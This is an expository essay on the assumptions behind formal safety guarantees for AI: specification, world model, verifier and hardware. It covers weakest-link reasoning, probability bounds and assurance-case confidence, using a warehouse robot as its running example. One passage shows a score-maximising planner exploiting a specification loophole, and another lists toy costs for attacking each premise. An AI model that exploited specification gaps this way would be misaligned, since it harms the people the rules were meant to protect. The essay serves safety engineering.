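# The weakest assumption in an AI safety guarantee: specification, world model, verifier and hardware

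## What a safety guarantee assumes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets a precisely written requirement. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, railways and the software of a Mars lander, and in the 2020s some researchers proposed it as a way to make advanced AI systems safe. Such a proof shows that a system is safe, in a defined sense, if certain assumptions hold, but it cannot establish those assumptions itself. An AI system that acts in the physical world needs four of them: the requirement captures what people meant, the mathematical description of the environment fits the real one, the proof is valid, and the computer runs the program that the proof is about. People rarely have equally good grounds for all four, which raises the question of how much the weakest one limits the whole guarantee.

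A proof covers more cases than a test, but it applies to a model of the system rather than the system itself. When a tester drives a robot through some rooms and records whether it hits anything, the result holds only for those runs. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves that robots running any of a broad class of control programs never hit a stationary obstacle. The proof leaves the top speed as a symbol, V, so it covers every speed from zero up to V for any value of V, which no number of test runs could do. But the model is a set of equations for how the robot brakes, turns and reacts, and the proof cannot show that those equations are realistic. Mitsch and colleagues write that collisions never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model".

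Proofs about pure software have the same limit. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a computer), always follows its specification. They assumed that the hardware, the compiler and some hand-written low-level code were correct. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) cite the view of Cliff Jones, a pioneer of these methods, that one can prove only that a program satisfies a formal specification, and that mathematics cannot settle whether that specification is useful.

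### Guaranteed safe AI

Most of the vocabulary for AI safety guarantees comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components together produce. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its environment. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies the guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.

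The definition sets a criterion for each component. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must produce a quantitative result, which can be a proof of perfect safety, a bound ("at most a 1% chance"), or an estimate that approaches a correct bound as computing time grows. The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, and err on the side of caution where feasible.

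An appendix puts this in symbols. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed safe AI system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ for which V(π, m) falls in some permissible set. For instance, if ψ is the probability of avoiding an accident, the permissible set might be all values of at least 0.999.

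For example, an AI system might plan the motion of a warehouse robot. A checker sends a plan to the motors only if it has a proof that the robot will stay below 0.5 metres per second whenever a person is within 2 metres. The planner is the policy, the speed rule is the specification, the equations for the robot, floor and people are the world model, and the checker is the verifier. Nobody needs to understand how the planner works, because the checker examines only its plans.

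*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model writes plans for a robot and a standard plan-checking program examines the drafts while the model is still reasoning. The checker classifies each draft as unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. Xu and colleagues note that "valid" is relative to the task specification they supply and assumes that the checker works. It does not cover mistakes in translating the real task into symbols, things the symbolic model leaves out, or failures of perception and physical execution.

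### The four premises

Those exclusions are close to a complete list of what any such guarantee takes for granted. Once the verifier has accepted a system, the guarantee has the form of an implication with four premises:

*specification adequacy* and *world-model fidelity* and *verifier soundness* and *hardware integrity* ⟹ the system is safe in the sense people intended

The premises have exact meanings:

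- Specification adequacy: the specification rules out the harms that people meant it to rule out.
- World-model fidelity: the real environment behaves in one of the ways the world model allows.
- Verifier soundness: whatever the verifier accepts does follow from the stated premises.
- Hardware integrity: the physical machine executes the verified program as its formal description says.

Each premise supports a different step of the argument, so the argument fails if any one is missing. If the verifier is sound, any plan it passes obeys the speed rule in every situation that the world model allows. If the world model is faithful, the actual warehouse on that afternoon is one of those situations. If the hardware is intact, the motors receive the commands in the plan. Together, these three premises imply that the real robot obeys the rule. If the specification is adequate, a robot that obeys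 the rule does not hurt anyone in the ways the rule was meant to prevent.

World-model fidelity, the easiest of the four assumptions to misread, requires predictions to be correct but not necessarily precise. The essay *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the framework's co-authors, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The prediction is vague, but a guarantee resting on it requires only that the temperature does stay below 50. A model can also predict very well on average and still miss the one case that injures someone. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, starts from the observation that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

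Any of the four can fail while the other three hold. For example, the specification fails if the robot obeys its speed rule, carrying a stack of crates past a worker at 0.3 metres per second, and the top crate slides off onto the worker's foot. The world model allowed for shifting loads, the proof was correct and the computer ran perfectly, but the rule only limited speed and people wanted it to prevent injuries.

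Suppose the world model assumes that the brakes always slow the robot by at least 2 metres per second every second. The robot approaches a standing worker at 2 metres per second and must slow to the limit of 0.5 before it enters the 2-metre circle. Slowing from speed v to speed u under a constant deceleration b takes a distance of (v² − u²)/2b, here (4 − 0.25)/4, or about 0.94 metres, so the checker passes a plan that starts braking 0.95 metres outside the circle. But someone has spilled water on the floor, and the real deceleration is half what the model assumes. The robot enters the circle at about 1.45 metres per second, nearly three times the limit. The proof was correct for a dry floor, but the model didn't allow for a wet one. If it had allowed for decelerations as low as 1, the checker would have rejected the plan. Mitsch and colleagues keep such bounds symbolic so that an engineer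 can use a more pessimistic number without redoing the proof.

A verifier's failure is harder to notice. For example, a programming error could lead the checker to accept an invalid proof and approve a plan that takes the robot past a packing bench at 1 metre per second while people are standing there. The rule would be right, the model would be accurate, and the computer would run the checker's code exactly as written, including the error.

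A hardware fault can change a plan's commands after every check has succeeded. For example, a computer might store a planned speed of 400 millimetres per second as a whole number. If the memory bit worth 1,024 flips, the command becomes 1,424 millimetres per second.

### Why hardware is on the list

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building the world model, the specification and the verifier by level, but give no such ranking for hardware. Their formal definition also omits hardware and treats the policy as a mathematical function. A physical machine has to compute that function, and if it computes something else, the proof doesn't apply to the deployed system.

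Under the framework, a guarantee should cover "physical, hardware, and software components", among other things. Its text also acknowledges that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. The remedy it describes, which comes from Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, is to use sensors, memory devices and processors that each come with a proof of their own. That would reduce what the guarantee assumes about hardware a good deal, but a proof about a processor still rests on a description of the processor. The developers of seL4 draw the same conclusion about their kernel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists hardware that works as the formal model predicts, inside its operating conditions and free of tampering, and adds that if a cosmic ray changes the memory, the proof's predictions no longer apply. Some assumptions about the physical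 world always remain, and people have to check them by other means.

Hardware integrity is kept separate from world-model fidelity for practical reasons. Logically, the computer is part of the world, and a world model could include the chance of a flipped bit, which would reduce the four premises to three. But a model of aisles, floors and people will usually leave out the computer in the robot's base, and floors and memory chips require different experts. If both premises came under one heading, reviewers could easily check the floor and forget to check the hardware.

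### Rushby's four claims

Safety engineers had divided the problem into parts before anyone applied such a division to AI, and their divisions differ slightly. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) starts from a customer who wants some change in the world and divides the case for a system into four claims: the requirements satisfy the customer's intent; the assumptions correctly describe the world; the specification satisfies the requirements, given the assumptions; and the implementation satisfies the specification, given the assumptions.

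The two schemes use the word "specification" differently. For Rushby, requirements describe only the effect that the system should have on the world, and the specification describes how the system will bring that effect about. The safety specification of Dalrymple and colleagues states which effects are acceptable, so Rushby would call it a requirement. With that adjustment, the first claim matches specification adequacy and the second matches world-model fidelity.

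The proof itself is meant to establish the third and fourth claims. Rushby points out that these relate documents to one another, so software can do much of the checking, whereas the first two relate a document to somebody's intentions or to the world. Engineers call work on the first two claims validation (is this the right system?) and work on the last two verification (is the system built right?). Rushby's scheme has no separate claim for either of the remaining two premises. Trust in the tools is a subsidiary doubt, which needs its own evidence. Components that the implementation depends on count as parts of the world, so their properties go among the assumptions.

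The two lists differ partly because they serve different purposes. Rushby's claims follow the order in which people build a system, from what the customer wants to the running code. The four premises cover only what the proof assumes, not what it establishes, so they are more useful for asking which assumption is weakest. There is no disagreement that the result is conditional. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a research agenda that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) describe formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions". They judged that such methods could not yet give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier AI systems.

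### When a premise fails

A safety guarantee establishes that a system is safe if certain assumptions are true. If one of them is false, the guarantee doesn't show whether the system is safe or unsafe, though people often conclude that it is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby use the logician's distinction between a valid argument, whose conclusion follows from its premises, and a sound one, which is valid and has true premises. A guarantee with a false premise is valid but not sound, and the system may still be safe.

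In the warehouse, assumptions often fail without causing harm. The floor may be wet when nobody is in the aisle, the checker may accept a faulty proof of a plan that happens to be harmless, or a flipped bit may sit in memory that the program never reads again. Rushby makes the general point that a faulty system may never fail, because it may never meet the circumstances that trigger the fault. The probability that a fault exists is therefore separate from the probability that it does damage.

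Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes how engineers used a verification tool on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. They showed that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but no proof covered the descent itself or hardware faults such as a short circuit or a defective transistor. Roughly half of Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk. Even a perfect proof about the software would therefore have left the other 80% unaddressed. Perseverance landed safely, and the lack of a guarantee did not mean that it was likely to fail.

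If the system causes a harm that people meant to exclude, at least one of the four premises was false, and an investigator can try to find out which. A false premise that has not yet caused harm may leave no trace, so a clean record is weaker evidence for the premises than it seems.

Dickson expects little from formal guarantees about AI in the physical world because they depend on assumptions. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that every strategy for AI safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that this one at least writes them down. The reply is fair, within limits, because a machine can sometimes check an assumption that is written down. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring a deployed system for signs that its world model is wrong, and handing over to a trusted backup when they appear. The warehouse robot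 could measure its deceleration every time it brakes and slow to a crawl if the figure falls below 2. This would deal with the wet floor but not the crate, because a robot that drops its load while moving at 0.3 metres per second still satisfies the speed rule on every measurement it requires.

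## Three meanings of "only as strong as its weakest link"

The phrase "only as strong as its weakest link" is used for three different claims about a safety guarantee. They concern how much support an argument gives its conclusion, the probability that all its premises are true, and the resources an attacker needs to defeat the guarantee. The weakest premise can exactly determine the degree of support or the resources needed for an attack, but it usually sets only an upper limit on the probability.

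Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers assign each premise a doubt, meaning the probability that it is false. They choose 0.01 for specification adequacy, 0.05 for world-model fidelity, 0.00001 for verifier soundness and 0.0001 for hardware integrity. These numbers are illustrative. Confidence is one minus doubt, so world-model fidelity is the weakest premise, with a confidence of 0.95.

### Degrees of support

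The oldest version of the claim comes from Theophrastus, Aristotle's successor as head of his school. It concerned arguments that combine a necessary premise with one that merely happens to be true. For example, every human being is necessarily an animal, and everyone in this room happens to be a human being. Aristotle thought it followed that everyone in the room is necessarily an animal. Theophrastus allowed only the weaker conclusion that everyone in the room is in fact an animal, because the second premise is not a necessary truth. Medieval logicians expressed this rule in the maxim *peiorem semper sequitur conclusio partem*, "the conclusion always follows the weaker part."

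The modern minimum rule applies the same idea to degrees. Under this rule, which the philosopher Pollock (2001) calls the weakest link principle in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, the conclusion of a deductive argument is exactly as justified as its least justified premise. Pollock extends the rule to reasonable but fallible inferences, such as believing a witness, by including each inference's strength in the minimum. The robot's guarantee would then have a support of 0.95. Raising confidence in the specification from 0.99 to 0.999 would not increase that support, and an argument with four premises at 0.95 would support its conclusion as well as an argument with one.

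The minimum is exact in possibility theory, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade did much to develop. The theory gives every conceivable situation a degree of possibility between 0 and 1. The certainty of a statement is one minus the possibility of the most possible situation in which it is false. Suppose the most possible situation with a wrong world model has degree 0.05, and the corresponding degrees for the other three premises are 0.01, 0.00001 and 0.0001. The most possible situation in which any premise is false then has degree 0.05, so the certainty that all four hold is exactly 0.95.

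The theory gets this result because it uses only the most possible way to fail and doesn't add up the others. That makes sense for someone who can rank possible failures but doesn't know how often they happen, and it works even when the levels are ordered but have no numbers. But a hundred ways to fail, each with possibility 0.05, rank as no worse than one. Anyone who wants to know how often a guarantee will fail needs to include them all.

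### The probability that all four premises hold

Among 100,000 guarantees with the doubts given above, the world model would be wrong in 5,000 on average, the specification in 1,000, the hardware in 10 and the verifier in 1. The total number with at least one false premise depends on how much these groups overlap. If the three smaller groups lie inside the group of 5,000, the total is 5,000. If no two groups overlap, it is 6,011. If the premises fail independently, it is about 5,960.

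The same reasoning works for any doubts d₁, d₂, d₃ and d₄. All four premises can hold only where the weakest one holds, so the probability that they all hold is at most the smallest confidence. The probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of the doubts, because adding them counts every overlap more than once. Together these give the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

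max(0, 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄)) ≤ P(all four hold) ≤ 1 − max(d₁, d₂, d₃, d₄)

Narrowing this range requires empirical information about how the failures overlap, which the formulas don't provide. The upper end is exact only if the weakest premise is false whenever any other premise is false. For the robot, this means the world model would have to be wrong whenever the specification is bad, the verifier is faulty or the computer is damaged. The lower end is exact if no two premises ever fail together. If the premises are independent, the probability lies between these extremes and equals the product of the four confidences.

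The gap between the two ends can be small or large, as a second set of doubts shows:

| | Doubts of 0.01, 0.05, 0.00001 and 0.0001 | Four doubts of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum (upper bound) | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Product (independent premises) | about 0.9404 | about 0.815 |
| One minus the sum of doubts (lower bound) | 0.93989 | 0.80 |

The minimum is a good summary in the first case, because the world model accounts for at least 83% of the total doubt. It is a poor summary in the second case, because the probability that something is wrong may be four times as high as the minimum implies, even though the weakest premise is no worse than in the first case.

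The probability that at least one of the four premises is false is between D and 4D, where D is the largest of the four doubts. It is at least D because the weakest premise alone is false with probability D. It is at most the sum of the four doubts, which can't exceed 4D because none of them is larger than D. With only four premises, the weakest link therefore gives the right order of magnitude, but an argument with a hundred premises could have a hundred times the doubt of its weakest one.

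The bounds also show which improvements help most. If the engineers replace the verifier with one that is ten times better, its doubt falls from 0.00001 to 0.000001 and the lower bound rises from 0.93989 to 0.939899. Even a perfect verifier would raise it only to 0.9399. A world model that is ten times better would raise it to 0.98489, which is 5,000 times the gain from the better verifier. Under the minimum rule, the engineers would also improve the world model first, but work on anything else would appear to have no benefit. Yet a specification that is ten times better would cut the sum of doubts from 0.06011 to 0.05111, or by about 15%. If that is much cheaper than a better world model, it could make sense to start there.

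The lower bound applies to the argument's conclusion as well as to its premises. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one premise must be false, so the probability that the conclusion is false cannot exceed the probability that at least one premise is false. Ernest Adams, who founded much of probability logic, built on this result. Adams and Levine call the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, and state as a theorem that the uncertainty of a soundly deduced conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Very reliable premises can therefore lead to a very unreliable conclusion only if there are many of them.

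Adding premises to an argument also widens the range of possible probabilities for its conclusion. *Degradation in Probability Logic*, by Wallmann and Kleiter, finds this effect in forms of inference with three or more premises and calls it degradation. The Fréchet bounds behave in the same way. If four premises each have a confidence of 0.95, the probability that all of them hold lies between 0.80 and 0.95. With twenty such premises, the range is 0 to 0.95.

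### Pollock's case against probability

Pollock knew that his principle conflicted with probability theory, and he thought probability theory was the wrong account of support. His best-known example is an engineer who uses a hundred independent measurements to calculate the size of a girder. If each measurement has a 0.99 probability of being right, the probability that they are all right is about 0.37. On a probabilistic account, he argues, the engineer could never be justified in using the hundred measurements together, yet engineers do this without hesitation. He concludes that deduction from justified beliefs must produce justified beliefs however many premises it uses, so the conclusion must have at least as much support as the weakest premise.

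The example is less convincing than it looks because an engineer normally adds a margin, so the girder will be strong enough even if several measurements are slightly off. The claim that the girder is strong enough therefore doesn't require all hundred measurements to be right, and its probability can be far higher than 0.37. But if the bridge hung from a chain of a hundred links, each with an independent 1% chance of breaking, it would depend on every link. About 63 out of 100 such bridges would fall, while an engineer who took 0.99 as the chance that the bridge would stand would expect only one to fall.

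Pollock gave two more arguments in *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, a paper published after his death. One is that every necessary truth has a probability of 1, so if justification worked like probability, people would have been fully justified in believing Fermat's last theorem for the centuries before Andrew Wiles proved it. Pollock considered this objection decisive.

Pollock's other argument is about computation. The philosopher Henry Kyburg had objected that a conjunction can be less probable than either of its parts, and he called the fallacy of joining uncertain beliefs together regardless "conjunctivitis". Pollock replies that a reasoner who multiplied confidences would first have to know which beliefs are independent. For example, if someone believes a claim with confidence 0.95 and conjoins it with a reworded version of itself, their confidence should stay at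 0.95, but multiplication gives about 0.90. Avoiding this mistake means recognising when two statements are equivalent, and no algorithm can do that for every pair of statements in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". The minimum, by contrast, is always quick to compute. People and machines must judge the strength of their beliefs quickly, so Pollock concludes that they cannot be doing it by multiplication.

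Verheij, in *Arguments and Their Strength*, answers from within probability theory. He notes that the lower of two beliefs' degrees of justification is a valid upper bound on the probability of their conjunction, and that Pollock turned this bound into an equation so that he could compute it quickly. Verheij also separates what would be justified for an ideal reasoner from what anyone has actually justified. Fermat's Last Theorem always had probability 1 in the ideal sense, and Wiles supplied the actual justification. Verheij accepts that it isn't always legitimate to join two well-supported beliefs. If one witness accuses one suspect and a second witness accuses another, each accusation may have some support while the claim that both are guilty has none.

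The argument from computation is the best of the three, but it counts against multiplying confidences more than against using probability. Adding up doubts is as quick as finding the smallest confidence, and it doesn't require knowing whether the claims are independent. The sum can be too pessimistic, since it counts the same doubt twice if a claim is repeated in different words, but it never makes an argument look better than it is. Pollock wanted a single degree of justification for each belief, which a pair of bounds doesn't supply, but bounds are enough for someone deciding whether to let a robot work near people.

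Lotteries are a harder test for the minimum rule. In a fair lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999999 probability of losing. Applied directly, the minimum rule would assign support of 0.999999 to the claim that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. The doubts sum to exactly 1, so the lower bound is 0, which is correct. Pollock avoids the absurd result by holding that the arguments about individual tickets defeat one another, because people know that some ticket will win, so nobody is justified in believing that a particular ticket will lose.

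Lasonen-Aarnio (2009), in *Is There a Viable Account of Well-Founded Belief?*, argues that this way out leads to a dilemma. Views built on the weakest link principle must either deny that people are justified in a great many ordinary beliefs or draw artificial distinctions between kinds of lottery. She doesn't think a probabilistic calculation would rescue this account of justified belief either, so the philosophical question remains open. Safety engineers mostly don't need to settle it, because they want to know how often a set of premises will include a false one, and that is a question about probability whichever theory of justification is right.

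### An attacker who chooses where to strike

The weakest link alone determines a guarantee's strength if, and only if, someone is looking for it. Suppose an attacker wants the robot to injure someone and can do so by defeating any one of the four premises. Pouring water on the floor to defeat the world model costs $10. Bribing someone to load crates badly, which exploits the gap in the specification, costs $500. Tampering with the robot's computer costs $2,000, and getting a faulty proof past the checker costs $500,000. An attacker who knows these costs will choose the water. Security engineers represent this with an attack tree, a diagram of the ways to reach a goal. When any one of several routes is enough, the cost of reaching the goal is the cost of the cheapest route.

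If the engineers fit sensors that detect wet floors, raising the cost of the first attack to $20,000, the attacker will switch to the crates, and the price of causing an injury will rise only to $500. Spending money to make the checker harder to fool adds no protection until the checker becomes the cheapest target. These features of the minimum rule looked wrong for chance failures, but they are right when an attacker chooses which premise fails. The result depends on the attacker knowing the prices and being free to choose. If the attacker had to guess which premise was easiest to defeat, the other premises would matter again.

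The order of the premises can also change. In the running example, hardware has a doubt of only 0.0001 because memory rarely fails by chance, but it is far easier to attack than the verifier. A low probability of accidental failure is poor evidence that a component will withstand deliberate interference.

A system that searches hard for high-scoring plans can resemble an attacker even though nobody intends harm. Suppose the planner's score is the number of crates it moves per hour, and the speed rule limits how fast the robot travels near people but not how high it stacks the crates. Tall, unstable stacks score well because they save journeys. Suppose one permitted plan in a million uses such a stack, and these plans score higher than all the others. A planner that picked a permitted plan at random would almost never choose one. A planner that examined ten million random permitted plans and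 kept the best would choose one with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^10,000,000, or about 0.99995.

Strong optimisation makes a flaw in the specification more likely to matter if it exists, but not more likely to exist, so the doubt of 0.01 doesn't change. The rarity of dangerous plans would protect people from a planner that chose at random, but it gives hardly any protection against one that searches for a high score. Closing nine loopholes out of ten may achieve little if the tenth raises the score as much as the others did and is just as easy to find. An attacker can likewise switch to whichever target is still exposed, but the planner selects for score rather than harm, so it will pass over any loophole that doesn't raise its score. Strong optimisation can also exploit errors in the world model or the verifier when a plan can gain from them.

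### How assurance engineers calculate confidence

People who must justify using an aircraft or a reactor often write an assurance case, a structured argument that links evidence about the system to a main claim such as "the system is safe". Each claim rests on subclaims, and sometimes on a side-claim that states the conditions under which that step works. Assurance 2.0 is a method for writing such cases, and its developers have changed their minds about how to calculate confidence in them.

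*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) offers two formulas: multiply the confidences of the subclaims and the side-claim, or add up their doubts and subtract the total from 1. When confidence is high, the choice makes little difference. With five subclaims and a side-claim at 0.99 each, both formulas give about 0.94. At 0.90 each, the first gives 0.53 and the second 0.40.

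Bloomfield and Rushby defend the product without assuming that the premises are independent. In a sound argument every claim has to be true, so an assessor who judges one subclaim is in effect assuming that the others hold. The product is exact if the engineers estimate their confidence in the world model assuming that the specification is adequate, their confidence in the verifier assuming that both of those hold, and so on. If they judge each premise in isolation, the product is exact only when the premises are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby expected reasonable estimates to lie between the two formulas, but the Fréchet bounds allow a wider range. When premises tend to fail together, the probability that they all hold can exceed the product and be as high as the probability of the least likely premise.

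Both formulas give very low figures for large arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a step with three subclaims and a side-claim, each held with 0.99 confidence, which gives the step a confidence of 0.96. If four such steps support another step of the same form, the product falls to 0.85. It falls to 0.52 at the third level and 0.07 at the fourth. The sum of doubts gives zero confidence at the fourth level. They acknowledge that modern aircraft are far safer than such figures suggest, and they treat the results as a way to compare arguments and find weak spots, not as literal estimates.

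By 2025 they had stopped recommending either formula for general use. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, explain that an argument can have several subclaims for quite different reasons, and that each reason calls for its own calculation. They illustrate this with three subclaims at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

- The sum of doubts gives 0.55, with no assumption about how the subclaims are related.
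- The product gives 0.612, if the subclaims are independent and all of them are necessary.
- A chain of conditional probabilities gives 0.761, if each subclaim builds on the ones before it and success at one stage makes the next more likely.
- An average gives 0.85, if each subclaim covers an equal and separate part of the problem, such as one of three hazards. A weighted average, for parts of unequal importance, gives 0.865.
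- The largest confidence, 0.9, is the answer if one subclaim already covers everything that the others do.
- Multiplying the doubts gives a confidence of 0.997, if the subclaims are independent lines of evidence for the same thing.

The last four results are all higher than the weakest confidence, 0.8. This does not contradict the Fréchet bounds, because in those cases the subclaims no longer all have to be true for the argument to work. If testing and code analysis each give good evidence that a program contains no unreachable code, a weak test need not limit confidence in that claim. So the weakest link principle fails for separate lines of evidence that support the same claim.

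Each of the four premises of a safety guarantee supports a different step, and the argument needs them all. The suitable calculation is therefore to multiply a chain of conditional probabilities, or to add up the doubts if nobody knows the conditional figures. An average would be misleading. For the robot it gives 0.985, which is higher than the confidence in the world model. If the engineers found that the verifier was unsound and set their confidence in it to zero, the average would still be about 0.73, even though the argument would have failed.

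Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA made this kind of objection to several methods of calculating confidence, using an argument with many strong subclaims and one very weak one. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in Assurance 2.0 reviewers first check whether the argument is logically sound, and would reject this one at that stage because nobody could judge the weak subclaim to be true. This check would catch a verifier known to be broken, but it gives less protection against a premise that reviewers accept with moderate confidence. For such premises, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using the product of confidences and the sum of doubts as supplementary warnings, since both respond sharply to one weak subclaim.

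Bloomfield and Rushby apply the chain to a published safety case for AI, whose main claim was that operators would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The case had three subclaims: monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day, staff update the safety case within five days of a detection, and the operators take the system offline within a day of the main safety claim becoming false. Stephen Barrett and colleagues, who wrote the case, were 48%, 81% and 56% confident in these subclaims, so the weakest link is 48%. The corresponding doubts of 52%, 19% and 44% add up to 115%, so the sum of doubts guarantees nothing. The product of the three confidences is about 21.8%, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue that it is exact here because each later subclaim already supposes that the earlier stage has succeeded. On these figures, the weakest link alone gives more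 than twice the procedure's actual chance of working.

A single number for confidence also hides how much is known. Subjective logic, a relative of probability theory, replaces it with three numbers that add up to 1: belief that a claim is true, disbelief (belief that it is false), and uncertainty. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic to calculate confidence throughout an assurance case. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it, belief is r/(r + s + 2), disbelief is s/(r + s + 2), and uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). When someone needs a single probability, the usual convention is to split the uncertainty evenly between true and false.

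Suppose the engineers have checked 18 comparable world models and found all of them accurate. Belief is then 0.9, uncertainty is 0.1, and the single probability is 0.95. If they had checked 998 models and found 949 accurate, the probability would also be 0.95, but the uncertainty would be only 0.002. In the first case, further checks could easily change the figure, while in the second the engineers can be fairly sure that about one such model in twenty is wrong.

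When a claim requires several others to be true, Herd and colleagues combine them by a form of multiplication. In their example, the main goal depends on two subgoals with beliefs of 0.82 and 0.85, which gives the main goal a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. They also assign an opinion to each step of reasoning. Even complete belief in all the evidence yields a belief of only 0.86 in the main goal, because some uncertainty remains about whether each step is justified. The multiplication assumes that the supporting opinions rest on separate bodies of evidence, which Herd and colleagues admit is often false in practice, for instance when several measurements come from the same dataset or AI model.

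### From the argument to the system

All these figures bound the support that the argument gives, which can differ from the probability that the robot is safe. The robot can be safe even if a premise is false, so the minimum of 0.95 doesn't cap that probability. The lower bound still applies, because the robot must be safe whenever all four premises are true. With the illustrative doubts, the probability of safety could therefore be anything from 0.93989 to 1.

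To get closer, the engineers need to know how dangerous the robot is when the argument fails. Bloomfield and Rushby write the overall risk as

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

where P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk if it isn't. Suppose the guarantee allows a 0.001 chance of an accident in a year, P is 0.94, and a robot with a false premise has a 0.02 chance of an accident. The overall risk is then about 0.0021, and more than half of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If a false premise made an accident certain, the risk would be about 0.061. Reducing the proven risk from 0.001 to zero would hardly change that figure.

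The risk from a false premise also depends on how long the system is used. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a system that never fails if it has no faults and fails with probability f on each use if it has one. If C is the confidence that it has no faults, the probability that it survives n uses is C + (1 − C)(1 − f)ⁿ. If we treat a false premise as a fault and set C to 0.94 and f to 0.01, the probability of survival is about 0.96 over 100 uses and very close to 0.94 over 1,000. Doubt about the argument may therefore look harmless in a short trial, but in a long deployment almost every hidden fault eventually causes a failure.

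The premises also differ in how much harm follows when they are false. Suppose a wrong world model leads to an injury within a year in only 2% of cases, because the floor is rarely wet when someone is in the aisle, while a flawed specification leads to one in 90% of cases, because the planner searches hard and exploits the flaw. The world model contributes about 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 to the risk of injury, and the specification contributes 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The world model is still the least-assured premise, but the engineers would prevent more injuries by working on the specification.

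## Specification adequacy and proofs of the wrong property

The warehouse engineers put their doubt that the specification was adequate at 0.01. A specification is inadequate if it states the wrong property, omits a harm, or is vacuous, meaning that every system satisfies it.

One wrong word can produce the wrong property. Suppose the engineers want the robot to stay below 0.5 metres per second whenever any person is within 2 metres, but their formula applies only when every person is within 2 metres. The two rules agree when there is one worker in the building, but if two workers are at opposite ends, the formula lets the robot pass either of them at full speed. The original speed rule also omits the harm from falling crates. The rule would be vacuous if it protected only people standing inside the storage racks and the world model never put anyone there. No plan could break it, so the checker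 would approve even a plan that drove the robot straight at a worker.

Nobody can prove that a specification is adequate, because a proof connects one formal statement to another, and what people want isn't a formal statement. Engineers could write their intentions as a second formula and prove that the specification implies it. That might help if the second formula were easier to read, but someone would still have to judge whether it matched what people wanted. Engineers therefore rely on evidence other than proof.

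### Evidence that a specification is adequate

Much of what people know about checking specifications comes from Lean, a language for writing mathematics and programs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one its author intended.

The most direct check is for an expert to read the formal statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. A mathematician who knew Lean would notice. Even if nobody did, the mistake would do little damage, because the kernel would reject any proof of a false statement.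 A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous, because the kernel will accept the proof.

This happened in November 2025, when an AI system called Aristotle proved a Lean version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Nguyễn (2025) reported the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a post on a forum for Lean users, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm the statement. Buzzard was right to be cautious, because Erdős had described the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them, and Aristotle had proved the easier version without that condition.

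Engineers can also test a specification on deliberately broken systems. If they alter the planner so that it passes workers at 0.6 metres per second and the checker still approves its plans, something is wrong with the rule or the checker. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) used this method on formal specifications for 500 real software bugs. They first confirmed that the original, buggy code failed each specification. Then they changed the corrected code one operator at a time, for example replacing a "less than" with a "greater than", and required the specification to reject most of the altered versions. Such tests find only the kinds of fault that someone thinks to introduce, so engineers who had never thought about falling crates wouldn't build a test robot that drops them.

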